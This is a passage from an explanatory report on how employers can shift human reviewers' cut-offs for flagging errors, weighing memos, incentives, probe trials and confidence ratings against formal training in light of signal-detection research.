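These costs don't rise in proportion to the number of flags. The first few extra flags may cost almost nothing, while further ones may overwhelm the people who check them. The formula treats W as fixed, so it is most reliable for small shifts. An employer who plans a large shift should estimate the cost of the whole new workload.

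### Cheaper ways to get more flags

If an employer wants more flags, a memo may get them in less working time than a course. An hour's training for 100 employees takes 100 working hours. A memo on how common errors are and how much worse a miss is than a wrong flag takes each employee five minutes to read, or about eight hours in all.

An instruction can shift people's cut-offs considerably. Sterchi and colleagues' instruction shifted the average cut-off of the 21 screeners who responded to it by about 0.67 standard deviations, measured on the curve for harmless bags. Including the ten screeners who hardly changed would lower the average shift to roughly 0.45. Reviewer A's course produced a shift of 0.52.

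Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, found that such differences between people are stable. They used instructions, payoffs and stated proportions of targets to encourage people to move their cut-offs in tests of memory and vision. On average people moved too little, but some moved them well and others not at all, and each person behaved similarly across sessions and kinds of encouragement. Neither personality nor motivation explained the differences.

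Layher and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kantner and colleagues in which people were told that the study phase of a memory test had malfunctioned, then were tested on pictures they had never seen. With no memories to use, they could do best by always giving the answer the scoring favoured. Many still varied their answers, so even clear incentives won't get everyone to do this.

Money does help in some searches. Navalpakkam and colleagues reduced the low-prevalence effect by rewarding correct answers and penalising misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) also reports a reduction from attaching high rewards to the rare targets.

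Kunar and colleagues tried cheaper incentives on students who searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers told some students, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These students missed fewer cancers than a control group but raised more false alarms, with no significant change in d'. Other students were also told, again falsely, that they raised too many false alarms. They still raised more of them and didn't miss significantly fewer cancers. In another experiment, a passage about how important the work was reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms. This may still have been a shift in bias, because c fell while d' didn't change significantly, and with 20 people per group the study could easily have missed a small rise in false alarms. An employer shouldn't lie to staff about their error rates, but could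 tell them their real rates or give them a similar passage.

Another option is to make errors seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the low-prevalence effect. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 trials with a known target and feedback among 250 ordinary ones, and compared this with a single burst. Both methods raised detection on the ordinary trials without more false alarms, although false alarms were below 2.2% throughout. The gain may reflect more than a change of cut-off, because eye-tracking suggested that the extra trials guided people's attention towards items resembling the known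 targets. The benefit was larger for targets that appeared often in the extra trials, so planting wrong dates in real reports may not help reviewers notice missing facts.

Becker and colleagues also discuss how Taylor and colleagues removed the low-prevalence effect entirely by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. People often picked the real target, but the method produces something like a false alarm in every display without one. When other researchers added a second step, asking people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

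None of these experiments compared an instruction with a course. The insurance company could make that comparison by adding a third group to its trial that receives only the memo. If that group's hits and false alarms rise as much as the trained group's, the company can avoid paying for the course.

The company could also leave the reviewers' cut-offs alone and set its own. If employees rate each report on the six-point scale, a manager can count "sound (a guess)" as a flag when misses would be serious, and change that rule when the workload grows. This may work even for people who ignore instructions. Layher and colleagues found that those who barely moved their cut-offs still kept their high-confidence answers for strong evidence, so their ratings should contain information that their yes-or-no answers don't.
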